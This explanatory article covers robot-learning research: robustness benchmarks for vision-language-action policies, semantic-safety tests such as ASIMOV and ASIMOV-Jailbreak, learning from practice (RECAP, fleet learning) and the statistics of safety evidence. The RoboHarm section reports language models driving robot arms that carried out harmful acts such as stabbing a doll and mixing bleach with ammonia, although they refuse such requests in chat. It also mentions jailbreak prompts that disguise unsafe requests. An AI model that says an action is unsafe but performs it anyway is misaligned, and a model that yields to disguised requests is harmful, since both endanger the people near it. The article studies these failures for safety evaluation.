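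Fitting the sensors is easier than getting the data to train with them. A policy learns what a reading means only from recordings that contain it, and most existing demonstrations consist of images and positions. Teleoperators often can't feel what the gripper touches, so they judge by eye and may squeeze harder than necessary. A policy that imitates them copies this habit, and the extra force ruins a ripe peach, though not a can of soup.

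### Whether the simulations can be trusted

A simulator only approximates friction, contact and the way cloth or food changes shape, so robots might fail in simulation at things they can do in reality, or the reverse. Fang and colleagues chose SimplerEnv because it ranks policies in much the same order as real trials do. But that evidence covers fewer than ten ordinary tasks on two kinds of robot, and it concerns the order of the policies, not their success rates, which could all be far higher or lower in reality. The ranking might also change when tasks are altered as they are in INT-ACT. Fang and colleagues are more critical of LIBERO, whose images are simple and whose demonstrations of each task nearly all follow the same path.

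Simulation quality affects the wrong-object results less than it affects the handling results. If an arm makes the same movement whether the instruction is "pick up the salad dressing" or "xxx", better physics wouldn't make it respond to the words. But a low rate of successful grasps may partly reflect how the simulator computes contact between a finger and a carrot.

Real robots show some of the same weaknesses. In the trials by Gao and colleagues, camera angle and new movement caused the most trouble, as did the camera and the arm's starting pose in LIBERO-Plus. The two studies used different models and tasks, and their results match only on which kinds of change are hardest. No one has run the full set of altered LIBERO tasks on a physical copy of the simulated table.

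Another objection is that the results reflect the fine-tuning more than the models. The developers had trained these policies on a few hundred recordings per suite, made in nearly fixed scenes, and a policy trained with the butter always in one place has little need to learn to locate it. The objection is sound, but the weakness still matters to buyers, because a factory that fine-tunes a VLA for its own packing station also collects its recordings in one place, with one camera and the same lighting. In Physical Intelligence's own tests, π0.7 reversed habits from its training data with the help of generated goal images, which suggests that much broader training weakens such shortcuts.

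### What newer models recover

The first tests used models from 2024 and 2025, and scores on LIBERO-Plus have risen considerably since. The best model that Fei and colleagues tested without extra training completed 69.6% of the 10,030 altered tasks. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80.0% for a newer model, ABot-M0, which had trained only on the standard LIBERO tasks and scores 96.8% on those. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for its own model, only 2.1 points above π0.5. When the starting pose was changed, every model in the 2025 study scored about 50% or less, but the newest model scores 96.2%. Changes of viewpoint and large rearrangements of the objects remain unsolved problems.

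Extra training on altered scenes also helps, though unevenly. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied recordings. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% under camera changes, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a changed starting pose.

LIBERO-PRO has proved much harder. *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used only its two most difficult changes, moved objects and a changed task, and reports that π0.5 averaged 11%, compared with about 86% on LIBERO-Plus. The two groups fine-tuned the model separately, but a difference this large is more likely to come from the tests. A policy can pass most of LIBERO-Plus by repeating the movement it learned, if it can cope with a different view or starting point, but in these two parts of LIBERO-PRO that movement ends at the wrong object.

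Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the order of training. In models such as π0, the part that produces movements starts with random parameters and learns from images, actions and instructions all at once. Each recording contains hundreds of images and actions but a single sentence, so this part soon learns to predict actions from the images alone. The errors it sends back during training then also damage the vision-language model. APT, short for action expert pretraining, divides the training into two stages based on the formula

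π(*a* | *v*, ℓ) ∝ π*ᵖ*(*a* | *v*) · *L*(ℓ | *v*, *a*).

The first factor describes which movements make sense in the scene, whatever the instruction, and the second describes how well the instruction fits each movement. In a scene with a mug and a jug, the first factor is high for grasping either one, and the word "jug" makes the second factor higher for grasping the jug. APT first trains the movement part on images and actions, with the instructions hidden and the vision-language model frozen. It then adds new layers for the instructions and trains the movement part on complete recordings. The best version also trains the vision-language model at this stage.

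The first stage deliberately produces the kind of policy that Lian and colleagues warn about, one that acts on images alone. According to Xu and colleagues, this policy differs in that it learns a range of possible movements before it receives any instructions, and the second stage only has to teach it to choose among them.

On the two LIBERO-PRO changes, the best version of APT averaged 27%, compared with 14% for LangForce and 11% for π0.5. When the tasks changed, APT scored 62% on the Spatial suite but between 12% and 20% on the other three, where π0.5 scored 1% or less. When objects moved in the Goal suite, APT did worse than π0.5, with 10% against 38%. Xu and colleagues say that in most of these failures APT went for the right object but hit obstacles on the way.

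A separate simulated test measured the first stage's contribution more cleanly. The arm had to pick up objects absent from its training data and put them in a container. The model succeeded in 84% of attempts with the first stage and 56% without it. When the surroundings were also unfamiliar, the rates fell to 58% and 34%.

These are real improvements, but a robot that fails nearly three quarters of the time after someone moves the objects or asks for something new is far from ready for an ordinary kitchen. There appear to be no results on these benchmarks for π0.7 or GEN-1.5, so we don't know whether the largest current models share this weakness.

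A buyer can get a rough answer without a simulator. The buyer puts two familiar objects on a table and asks the robot for one of them ten times, swapping their places at random, then does the same for the other. Each time, the buyer notes which object the gripper goes to first, whether or not the grasp succeeds. A robot that always went to the same spot, or chose at random, would have about a one in a thousand chance of getting all ten attempts right in a given series. A robot that always went to the same object would pass one series and fail every attempt in the other.

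## Tests of whether robots recognise dangerous objects and actions

A robot that finds the right object and grips it well can still cause harm if the request is dangerous. A robot that can handle any object can pick up a knife, mix cleaning products or set a plastic bowl on a hot stove. On a programmed line, an engineer can assess the hazards of every part before the arm starts, but a household with 200 objects has 19,900 possible pairs of them. The hazards also depend on where the robot puts the objects and who is in the room.

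Collision protection does little to stop a robot from using objects dangerously. Fences, scanners and limits on speed and force reduce the danger from a robot arm's movement, but pouring ammonia into bleach takes only a slow, gentle movement, and the resulting gas can injure people well beyond the arm's reach. Putting a bowl on a stove takes the same movement whether the stove is hot or cold. Researchers use the term "semantic safety" for avoiding harm that depends on what objects are and what they do. Google DeepMind has tested for it since March 2025 with a series of benchmarks called ASIMOV.

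### How the ASIMOV scenes are built

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) presents the first benchmark, which draws on reports of real injuries and on ordinary pictures. According to TensorFlow's dataset catalogue, software creates one set of scenes by adding something undesirable to real images from RoboVQA, a collection of robot recordings. It then generates both acceptable and unacceptable instructions for the altered scene. A model has to judge which instructions are acceptable, and its alignment rate is the share of its judgements that agree with the benchmark's labels.

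The researchers also gave models a "constitution", a set of safety rules in ordinary language at the start of the prompt. When software amended one computer-written constitution, the alignment rate rose from 68.7% to 80.6%, which removed 38% of the wrong judgements without retraining. Anyone who can edit the rules can therefore change the model's judgements, so a log of such a robot's actions needs to include the rules it was given.

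For the second version, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues started from written accounts of injuries and from the operating limits of particular robots. They used generative models to turn these into realistic images and videos in which a safe situation becomes unsafe. Waiting for robots to cause enough real accidents would provide little data at a high human cost, they argue in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025). The benchmark has three parts:

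- In the injury part, the model estimates how likely and how severe an injury is.
- In the constraints part, it receives an image and safety rules for a specific robot, and has to mark points in the image that comply with the rules.
- In the video part, it has to give the last moment at which someone could have prevented the injury.

In one of DeepMind's examples, a child approaches an electrical outlet. The model identifies electric shock as the risk and gives 3.5 seconds as the last moment to intervene.

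The models that Jindal and colleagues tested tended to score lower on images, videos and actions than on text. This is a serious weakness in a robot, which usually has to find hazards in camera images. A model may correctly answer that compressed air cans explode when heated, yet fail to spot one beside a burner in an image.

An independent benchmark, *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the problem persists in newer models. It has 1,092 tasks about single moments and 540 about longer sequences. The best reference model, Claude Opus 5.5, made completely correct decisions in 56.1% of the single-moment tasks and 61.5% of the longer ones.

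Scores on these tests can't be converted into an error rate for a home, where dangerous requests are rare. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous and a model judges 95% of both dangerous and harmless requests correctly. Over 1,000 requests, it would probably catch the dangerous one, but it would also refuse about 50 harmless ones. Its owner might well look for a way to switch the safety check off.

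### A model that supervises another model

Gemini Robotics ER 2 (short for "embodied reasoning"), which Google DeepMind released in July 2026, has to act on its judgements as well as state them. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) explains that the model talks to people and plans the steps of a task, then hands the movements to a separate VLA. ER 2 produces only text and calls the VLA as a tool, much as a chatbot calls a search engine.

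DeepMind therefore introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark for this supervising role. It measures whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when it is uncertain, according to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026). DeepMind has published the benchmark openly, according to Clubic's *Google dévoile Gemini Robotics ER‑2*, so other developers can run it on their own models.

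Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 outperformed its predecessor, ER 1.6, and other companies' models on tests of following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. ER 2 also stopped a humanoid robot when a person came close and had it resume work once the area was clear, though Hansen and Xu don't give the number of trials.

Timing may limit this kind of protection. In a separate test, ER 2 had to find the moment in a video when an event occurs, such as when to stop pouring coffee. It was right 91.3% of the time, and its answers were off by 0.96 seconds on average. Even a slow arm, moving at 250 millimetres per second, travels 240 millimetres in that time.

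In Gemini Robotics 2.5, released in November 2026, Google's general-purpose model Gemini 4 Argon supervises the robot's decisions. DeepMind tested it with ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a set of prompts that disguise unsafe requests. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that Argon resisted 99.5% of the prompts and ER 2 resisted 82%, while UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* gives 98.8% and 73.5%. UA.News also reports that there were 1,500 prompts, so if each counted once, Argon failed on between 8 and 18 and ER 2 on between 270 and about 400. Both reports show a large improvement, but the figures are the company's own, and they measure the supervising model, not the robot's movements.

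### How a correct judgement can fail to prevent harm

Suppose someone asks a robot to clean a sink, and its supervising model can answer correctly that bleach and ammonia must not mix. The model may still send the VLA steps that each look harmless, such as "pick up the bottle" and "pour it into the bucket", without checking what is already in the bucket. The VLA may also carry out a safe instruction wrongly. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, an arm picked up soup instead of salad dressing, and a cleaning robot could similarly pick up bleach when the instruction was to pick up dish soap.

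Many robots have no supervising model, so the instruction goes straight to the vision-language-action model (VLA). Benchmark questions also direct a model's attention to safety, whereas in ordinary use a person just asks for something. The survey *From bits to atoms* (2026) therefore argues that text-based tests are a limited guide and that evaluation has to move to physical settings.

### Dangerous requests to real robot arms

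In September 2026, Robocurve, a company that evaluates robots, used a test called RoboHarm to check whether robots recognise dangerous objects and actions. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* lists its five tasks: stabbing a baby doll, putting a can of compressed air on a burner, pushing a screwdriver into a toaster, placing a power bank in a pot of water, and pouring containers labelled bleach and ammonia into one cup. Most of the instructions didn't mention the danger, so the AI model controlling the robot had to recognise it from the scene.

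Each scene also contained a harmless object, such as bread or a kettle, according to ČT24's *„Probodni, co není chleba.“ AI vícekrát poslechla, robot „útočil“ na panenku*. Three models received each instruction 20 times. People then used the video and transcript to sort every trial into one of five categories, from a safety refusal to a completed harmful act.

Two of the models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, are general language models that received camera images and sent positions to a pair of arms. The third, MolmoAct2 from the Allen Institute for AI, is a VLA and can't reply in words.

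| Model (100 trials each) | Refused for safety | Attempted the harmful act | Completed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20 | 80 | 34 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 97 | 60 |
| MolmoAct2 | 0 | 71 | 6 |

The 97% in the headlines is for Astra alone. Together, the three models attempted 248 of 300 trials, or 83%. Tom's Hardware and Origo's *Nyugtalanító kísérlet* (2026) report two refusals by Astra, but Leong (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Stabbed A Doll 17 Times*, reports none.

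Fable refused all 20 requests to stab the doll and attempted the task in each of its other 80 trials. The doll instruction was the only one that named a violent act, and the doll was the only target that looked human, so either could have caused the refusals. Asking Fable to stab a cushion would help separate these two explanations.

Many of the harmful attempts failed because the robots were clumsy. With the toaster, Fable succeeded in 6 of 20 trials and Astra in 7. MolmoAct2's low numbers also reflect a lack of skill, since it had completed none of 100 trials on another Robocurve benchmark eight days earlier. Clumsiness will prevent less harm as robots become more capable. The arms overheated in 25 trials, but excluding those trials changes each model's completion rate by less than three percentage points.

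RoboHarm had 300 trials but only five scenes, with one wording for each. Repeating a scene 20 times shows how consistently a model responds to it, but not much about how it would respond to other hazards. Robocurve didn't test Gemini, and Origo points out that the results don't show how current household or industrial robots behave.

Robocurve's trials show that a separate movement policy is not the only possible cause of unsafe actions, because Fable and Astra chose the arm positions themselves. Jay Chooi, a co-founder of Robocurve, told reporters that such models consistently refuse harmful requests in chat but stop doing so once connected to an arm. A tester could measure this gap directly by showing a model the images from each trial, asking whether the requested action is safe, and comparing the answer with what the model did. A model that called an action unsafe but had carried it out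 anyway would need a check before every action, while one that wrongly called it safe would need to get better at recognising hazards. Robocurve has published logs and video from all 300 trials, so another group could run this test without a robot.

### Harm during successful tasks

A robot can also carry out a harmless request in a harmful way, for example by knocking over a glass while putting a coffee pot on the burner. Most benchmarks count this as a success because they check only where the pot ends up. SafeVLA-Bench, a simulated test described in *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), checks safety rules throughout each attempt. A rule might, for example, forbid the arm from hitting any other object.

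Policies that completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks were unsafe in 18 to 28% of attempts. Fewer than 10% of attempts failed, so at least 8 to 18% of all attempts were both successful and unsafe. In RoboCasa, a set of simulated household tasks, 38 to 56% of successful attempts broke at least one rule. How serious these violations are depends on the rules, which may count both a light bump and a broken glass.

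Telling a robot to be careful may not make it act safely. In another test covered by *When the World Is the Test Suite*, language models that control robots by writing programs were instructed to avoid obstacles but displaced them in most attempts. A different research team stopped its tests on a real robot after a model's unsafe actions damaged the hardware.

DeepMind has also published results on how robots behave. According to Infobae, Gemini Robotics 2.5 checks the robot's reasoning while it moves, and safe completion of tasks rose by 33% with obstacles nearby and by 43% with people nearby. Nobody outside the company has verified these figures, and they are hard to interpret without the starting rates. If the starting rate were 60%, for example, a 33% relative increase would raise it to 80%, while an increase of 33 percentage points would raise it to 93%.

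### The case for layered protection

Developers don't claim that a model will recognise every hazard. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares its semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese: each has holes, but together they stop most accidents. Mynavi News' *Google、次世代ロボットAI「Gemini Robotics 1.5」などを発表* (2025) reports that the safeguards for Gemini Robotics 1.5 included reasoning about safety before acting and triggering systems such as collision avoidance when necessary.

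How much protection several safety layers provide depends on whether they miss the same hazards. If two layers each miss 10% of hazards independently, only 1% get past both. But suppose both layers rely on the same camera images, and 5% of hazards don't show in them, perhaps because a bottle's label faces the wall. If each layer still misses 10% overall, and its other misses are independent, about 5.3% of hazards get past both. A locked cupboard for chemicals or a stove that switches itself off would therefore add more protection than a second model using the same images.

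The evidence is strongest for the physical layer, for the hazards it covers, because engineers can measure how quickly an arm stops. The evidence for the semantic layer is mostly answers to test questions and DeepMind's own figures. DeepMind's description of the framework gives no results for the operational layer.

Stopping when a person approaches falls between the semantic and physical layers. Parada calls it a key requirement of the standards for robots that work beside people, but according to DeepMind's framework page, its version is not a guaranteed safety-rated system, so a factory would still need certified sensors to stop the arm. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), also tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work. This includes settings where a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury or property damage, which, read literally, would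 rule out most work at a hot stove.

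## π*0.6: a robot that improves from its own work

Google's QT-Opt arms got better at grasping through practice, but each attempt lasted a few seconds and ended with a simple check for an object in the gripper. Making an espresso takes minutes, and an early mistake may cause trouble only much later. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence presented π\*0.6, a version of its π0.6 model that learns such jobs partly from its own attempts. The announcement, *π\*0.6* (2025), explains that imitation easily produces a robot that succeeds half the time, but that making one succeed every time at human speed is very hard.

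The company calls its training method RECAP. As Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) explain in *π\*0.6*, the accompanying paper, developers start with a model trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations and fine-tune it on demonstrations of one job. They then go through six steps:

1. The robot attempts the job many times, and people label each attempt a success or a failure.
2. During some attempts, an expert watches and takes over by teleoperation when the robot makes a mistake.
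3. The developers train a second model, the value function, to predict from the camera images how many steps remain until the job is successfully finished.
4. Software uses these predictions to calculate how much each recorded action improved the robot's prospects. It marks the action positive if the result is above a threshold and negative if not. Human corrections always count as positive.
5. The developers retrain the policy on good and bad recordings alike, with the mark as an extra line of text in the prompt.
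6. When the robot works, the software always sets the mark to "positive".

They can then repeat the cycle with the improved policy. The marks resemble the quality scores in π0.7's prompts, but people assigned those scores themselves. In RECAP, people judge only whole attempts, and the value function turns their judgements into marks for thousands of separate actions.

### The reward and the advantage

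Each step of an attempt earns a reward *r*:

- 0 at the last step of a successful attempt;
- −*C* at the last step of a failed attempt, where *C* is a large constant;
- −1 at every other step.

The rewards from any moment to the end therefore add up to the negative of the number of steps left, minus a large penalty if the attempt fails. The value function *V*(*o*) estimates this total from the current observation *o* and the instruction. The software rescales the values for each job so that they lie between −1 and 0.

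The advantage compares the robot's prospects before and after a short stretch of movement:

*A* = *r*ₜ + … + *r*ₜ₊₄₉ + *V*(*o*ₜ₊₅₀) − *V*(*o*ₜ).

The arms receive 50 commands a second, so the two observations are one second apart. The 50 rewards normally add up to −50. If the robot gets exactly 50 steps closer to the finish in that second and its risk of failure doesn't change, the advantage is zero.

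This espresso example uses invented numbers. The robot is about to pick up the portafilter, the handled metal basket that holds the ground coffee, and must later lock it into the machine. From this point, it needs another 2,700 steps and fails 6% of the time. With a failure penalty of 10,000, the value is −2,700 − (0.06 × 10,000) = −3,300. The table shows three ways the next second might go.

| After one second | Steps left | Chance of failure | New value | Advantage |
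|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gripper holds the portafilter straight | 2,650 | 2% | −2,850 | +400 |
| The gripper is still on its way | 2,650 | 6% | −3,250 | 0 |
| The gripper holds the portafilter at an angle | 2,650 | 10% | −3,650 | −400 |

The crooked grasp gets a negative mark even though nine out of ten such attempts succeed. A method that copied every successful attempt would copy those nine crooked grasps too. The calculation only works if the value function can distinguish crooked grasps from straight ones in the camera images and has been trained on enough attempts of both kinds.

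Suppose the robot currently grasps the portafilter straight half the time. The value function, which makes some errors, marks 70% of straight grasps and 10% of crooked ones as positive. It therefore marks 40% of all grasps as positive, and 87.5% of those are straight (0.35 ÷ 0.40). A policy that has learned this pattern will grasp straight 87.5% of the time when its prompt contains the positive mark.

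For most jobs, Amin and colleagues set the threshold so that about 40% of the data from new attempts counted as positive. For folding T-shirts, where the robot was already reliable but slow, they raised it until only about 10% did.

The software leaves the mark out of 30% of the training examples, so the policy also learns how the robot behaves without it. The developers can then strengthen the mark's effect, as with π0.7's labels:

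π̂(*a* | *o*) ∝ π(*a* | *o*) · [π(*a* | *o*, positive) / π(*a* | *o*)]^β.

The robot in the example grasps straight 87.5% of the time with β = 1 and 98% of the time with β = 2. Amin and colleagues normally use β = 1 because high settings can make the movements too aggressive.

### What practice improved

Amin and colleagues trained a separate policy for each job. The table compares the final policies with those fine-tuned only on demonstrations.

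| Job | Time limit | New attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 200 seconds | 300 in each of two rounds, without corrections | Throughput up 50% |
| Folding 11 types of laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 500 seconds | 450 autonomous, 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Making a double espresso | 200 seconds | 414 autonomous, 429 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
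| Folding, labelling and stacking factory boxes | 600 seconds | 600 autonomous and 360 with corrections in each of two rounds | Throughput doubled |

The T-shirt policy succeeded more than 90% of the time after the first round, and the second mainly made it faster. With boxes, throughput fell after the first round and doubled only after the second, so a factory that installed the first update would have had a less productive robot until the second update.

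The announcement gives a success rate of over 90% without excluding any job, but the paper excludes the varied laundry from that figure. The company also filmed long, uninterrupted runs in which the robots assembled 59 boxes for a chocolate factory and folded 50 unfamiliar garments in a new home. These runs show endurance but are a poor measure of how often a robot fails.

In another test, the team tried to stop the robot from folding a T-shirt with the collar facing down. They laid an orange T-shirt on the table in a position that often led to this mistake. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time. According to the main text, this improvement came from reinforcement learning alone, without any corrections from people. But an appendix lists about 1,000 autonomous attempts and 658 with corrections for this test, so it is unclear whether practice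 alone removed the fault. The appendix also describes the 600 autonomous box attempts as demonstrations. If that is right, people taught the robot more of the box job than the main text suggests.

### Other ways to learn from the same recordings

Amin and colleagues compared RECAP with two established methods on the T-shirt job. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) imitates all the recorded actions but gives more weight to those with a higher advantage. A typical weight is exp(*A*/λ), where λ controls how strongly the advantage counts. With λ = 200, the straight grasp in the espresso example would count about 55 times as much as the crooked one. AWR therefore makes little use of poor recordings, while RECAP trains on them fully and labels them as poor. In the test, AWR reached a reasonable success rate, but its policy was much slower than RECAP's.

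Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, and it limits how far each update can change the policy. It requires the probability of each action, which flow matching doesn't provide directly, so the team used an approximation. PPO also works best when the robot collects new attempts after every few small policy updates, which is slow on real machines. To keep training stable on older recordings, the team had to limit each update severely, and they had trouble improving on the starting policy with PPO.

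All three methods used the same recordings. RECAP's improving policies had produced some of these, which gave AWR and PPO a slight advantage. But a single group implemented and tuned all three methods, and tested them on only one job. The result is good evidence that RECAP suits large flow-matching models and stored data, but weaker evidence that it is the best method in general.

### What people still do

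RECAP relies on people to label attempts, correct mistakes and reset the scene. The labels largely determine what the robot learns. An espresso attempt counts as a failure if the robot spills coffee or drops the portafilter, so training discourages both. The reward has no separate term for pressing too hard or moving too close to a person. But every extra step loses the robot a point, so training also favours speed. If a fast movement sometimes chips a cup and the labellers don't count that as a failure, training may well make the movement more common.

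Corrections help with large mistakes and show the robot solutions it would be unlikely to find by itself, since its own attempts mostly vary only slightly. About half of the espresso attempts included corrections. RECAP treats every correction as good, although Amin and colleagues acknowledge that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality and that taking over disrupts the robot's work.

The policy changes only between rounds, so the developers can test it and save a copy before they replace it. A round of box assembly had 960 attempts of up to ten minutes each, which is at most 160 robot hours, or about 53 hours on each of the team's three robots.

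Each round also restarts from the original pre-trained model instead of the latest version. Amin and colleagues found that this helped to avoid drift, the buildup of unwanted changes from one version to the next. The recordings carry over, so a failure that someone mislabels as a success in the first round will still influence the third. But if the developers find the error, they can correct the label and retrain from the original model, and the error will not affect the new policy. This would be harder if each version were built on the one before.

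### Learning in minutes with RL Token

Hundreds of attempts are a lot of practice if a robot only needs to plug in a cable more quickly. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (March 2026) presents a faster method for short, precise stages of a job. It leaves the large VLA frozen and trains two small networks beside it.

The developers first train an extra part of the VLA to compress its internal results into a short summary, the "RL token". One of the small networks, the critic, estimates how well a movement will turn out. The other, the actor, receives the token and the VLA's proposed movement, which it edits. Training keeps the edited movement close to the proposal unless the critic predicts that a different movement will work better. It also sometimes hides the proposal, because the actor might otherwise just copy it. The networks are small enough for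 a computer on the robot to update them hundreds of times a second, so the robot can improve after each attempt.

The original model took a median of 228 steps to plug in an Ethernet cable, and people steering the robot took a median of 146. After training, the robot's median fell to 66, and half of its attempts were faster than any human demonstration in the dataset. Training took two hours but used only 15 minutes of robot data. Resets and other overhead took up the rest, so even much faster learning would save little time unless the robot could also unplug the cable and start again by itself.

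The robot's behaviour changes while the VLA's files stay the same, as with a demonstration in GEN-1.5's context window. A log would therefore also have to include a copy of the small networks as they were at each attempt.

### Humanoid's claim about bottles, cans and bags

Humanoid, a company that builds robots for factories and warehouses, reported in June 2026 that practice with one object also helps with others. *KinetIQ Ascend* describes a robot that takes an item out of a cluttered box and hands it to a person. The robot practised for about three days with only water bottles. Its success rate with bottles rose from 80% to 98%, and it handed over 85% more of them per hour. It also handed over 40% more snack cans and 13% more small soft bags per hour.

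Humanoid correctly says that the robot had never seen the cans and bags during this practice, but the starting policy had already learned from demonstrations with various objects, including the ones in these tests. The result suggests that practice with one familiar object can help with other familiar objects, but doesn't show that it helps with new ones. Humanoid reports only throughput for the cans and bags, so some of the gain may come from faster movement instead of better grasping. The company also points out that the bags need a grasping strategy that the robot had no chance to practise on bottles.

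Humanoid trains its robots with PPO, which did badly in a comparison by Amin and colleagues. This doesn't necessarily contradict their result, because Humanoid's robots collect new attempts throughout training, while Amin and colleagues applied PPO to stored attempts.

The write-up also describes a misleading gain during long practice. In one run, the average reward rose from about 0.6 to 0.75 because the surroundings had become easier, though the robot had learned nothing useful. The robot was also using the old, frozen policy for about 10% of its attempts, and the reward for those had risen just as much. Humanoid now measures every gain against a frozen policy running at the same time.

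In other runs, an arm that wasn't needed for the job slowly drifted out of position. Each new series of movements is supposed to begin with the last part of the previous one, but the reward didn't cover this, so the policy gradually stopped doing it. The errors built up from one series to the next until the joints began to oscillate. Humanoid solved this by adding a term to the training objective that penalises a mismatch between one series and the next.

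A robot trying out new movements may also damage itself or its surroundings. Humanoid measures the force at the wrist, and when the force exceeds a limit, the software stops the arm and quickly reverses its latest movements. This also ends the attempt, so the policy learns to avoid triggering the limit. RECAP's reward has nothing comparable to discourage excessive force.

Humanoid wants its robots to keep learning at customers' sites and to count each intervention by a supervisor as a failure. No one would then have to label every attempt, but the quality of the training would depend on supervisors noticing mistakes, because the robot would get no signal about the ones they missed.

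### Fleets that share what they learn

One robot encounters only a few of the problems that can arise in a job, so developers also combine the experience of many robots. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) connected 16 two-armed robots made by AgiBot to a central computer. The robots shared one policy for eight jobs, including restocking shelves, brewing tea and packing shoes, and people intervened when necessary. The computer trained the policy on attempts from all the robots and sent out a new version every 50 training steps, which each robot loaded between attempts.

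This phase lasted four hours and produced about 60 robot-hours of data. On the four longest jobs, the average score rose from 0.79 to 0.91. The team's own version of RECAP scored 0.77. These scores are averages over the steps of a job, with half a point for a step that needed a second try, so they overstate how often a whole job goes well.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a larger experiment, with up to 96 AgiBot robots. In one job, the robot takes two to three minutes to pack a phone, a charger, a cable, a case and a manual into a box. The policy first learned from demonstrations and corrections, but in the final stage of training it learned only by imitating the fleet's successful attempts.

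The failed attempts determine which parts of the successful attempts the policy trains on most. When a robot fails to fit the charger into the box, for example, the software takes up to three seconds of camera images and joint positions from shortly before the end of the attempt. It searches all the robots' successful attempts for the most similar moments, typically ten. The policy then trains more often on those moments and on about a second of movement before and after each. The method needs no value function, because the software does not estimate how good individual actions were.

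With 96 robots, the success rate for packing phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. The team measured this on two robots that had contributed no training data. Because there were only 120 trials, the true final rate could be between about 94% and 99.5%. The average success rate across five jobs rose from 81.0% to 97.3%.

Smaller fleets did less well. With 16 robots, the phone policy reached 86.7%, but with eight, both it and a policy for assembling stools became worse than before training. The results also depended heavily on which attempts the policy trained on. When the 16-robot version trained on all successful attempts equally, its success rate fell to 64.2%, well below where it had started, perhaps because most of those attempts repeated what it could already do.

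Each robot worked for the same length of time regardless of fleet size, so 96 robots collected about six times as much data as 16. The experiment shows that more experience helped, but 16 robots working six times as long might have done just as well as 96.

RECAP did poorly in this study too, reaching 75.0% on packing phones, slightly below the policy it started from. However, the team ran only one round, and Amin and colleagues also saw throughput fall after their first round of box assembly. Each of these groups found that its own method worked best, and no independent group appears to have compared the methods.

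The 96 robots also needed a lot of human work. Operators labelled every attempt, reset the scenes and watched for safety problems, and the robots stopped for an hour while the operators had lunch. On average, a technical fault interrupted one of the robots every 22 minutes, but the others kept working, so faults took up only 1.3% of total robot time.

### Batch and continuous updates

These methods differ greatly in how much of the system they change and how often.

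| Method | What training changes | When the robot's behaviour changes |
|---|---|---|
| RECAP | The whole policy, starting again from the pre-trained model | After a round of several hundred attempts |
| RL Token | Two small networks beside a frozen VLA | After each attempt |
| *Learning while Deploying* | The part of the shared policy that produces movements | Every 50 training steps |
| *Learning from Fleet Experience* | The shared policy | Every 500 training steps in the standard setting |

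Frequent updates let the robots put what they have learned to use sooner, and their next attempts reveal the new policy's mistakes instead of the old one's. But updates can also be too frequent. In the phone-packing experiment with 16 robots, the success rate was 75.0% with an update every 100 training steps, 86.7% with one every 500 and 80.0% with one every 1,500. The researchers suggest that very short intervals leave too little time to collect experience with each version of the policy.

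The 120 test trials that established the 98.3% success rate would take four to six robot hours, not counting resets, while the whole training run with 96 robots lasted less than seven hours of working time. A fleet that updates its policy several times during a shift will therefore mostly run versions that nobody has tested this thoroughly.

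## What each software update does to the evidence that a robot is safe

Suppose a warehouse has ten robots that each make 1,000 picks a day, all running the same learned policy, which the developer updates every week. Most failed picks do no harm, but a few injure someone or cause serious damage. The warehouse's operator wants evidence that these harmful failures occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 picks. This target isn't especially strict, since a fleet that only just met it would have a harmful failure about every ten days.

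### How many clean picks the evidence requires

If every pick has the same probability *p* of a harmful failure, the chance of *n* clean picks in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to exp(−*np*) for small *p*. The 95% upper confidence limit excludes any *p* that would give a clean run this long less than a 5% chance, so the limit is where exp(−*np*) = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so *np* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

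| Clean picks | Time for ten robots | Failure rate they support |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 day | Below 1 in 3,300 |
| 70,000 | 1 week | Below 1 in 23,000 |
| 300,000 | 30 days | Below 1 in 100,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 300 days | Below 1 in 1,000,000 |

The developer replaces each version after 70,000 picks, less than a quarter of what the target requires. If the count restarts with every update, the fleet can never support a claim better than 1 in 23,000.

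A week without a harmful failure is also weak evidence that a version meets the target, because a policy with twice the permitted failure rate would have such a week about a quarter of the time. If one harmful failure occurs, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and the fleet needs 47 days instead of 30 to show that the version meets the target.

### Why new objects break the rule

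The rule assumes that picks are independent, that conditions stay the same and that someone notices every harmful failure. Suppose the week's 70,000 picks covered 500 products, with 140 picks of each. If the danger depends mainly on the product, the 140th pick of the same shampoo bottle adds little information. The week is then closer to 500 trials than to 70,000, and it supports only the claim that the policy handles fewer than 1 in 167 products dangerously.

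Suppose the warehouse adds an aerosol can that makes up 0.1% of picks, and the policy squeezes it hard enough to burst it one time in ten. The fleet will burst one can a day, which is ten times the permitted rate, and none of the earlier picks could have revealed this.

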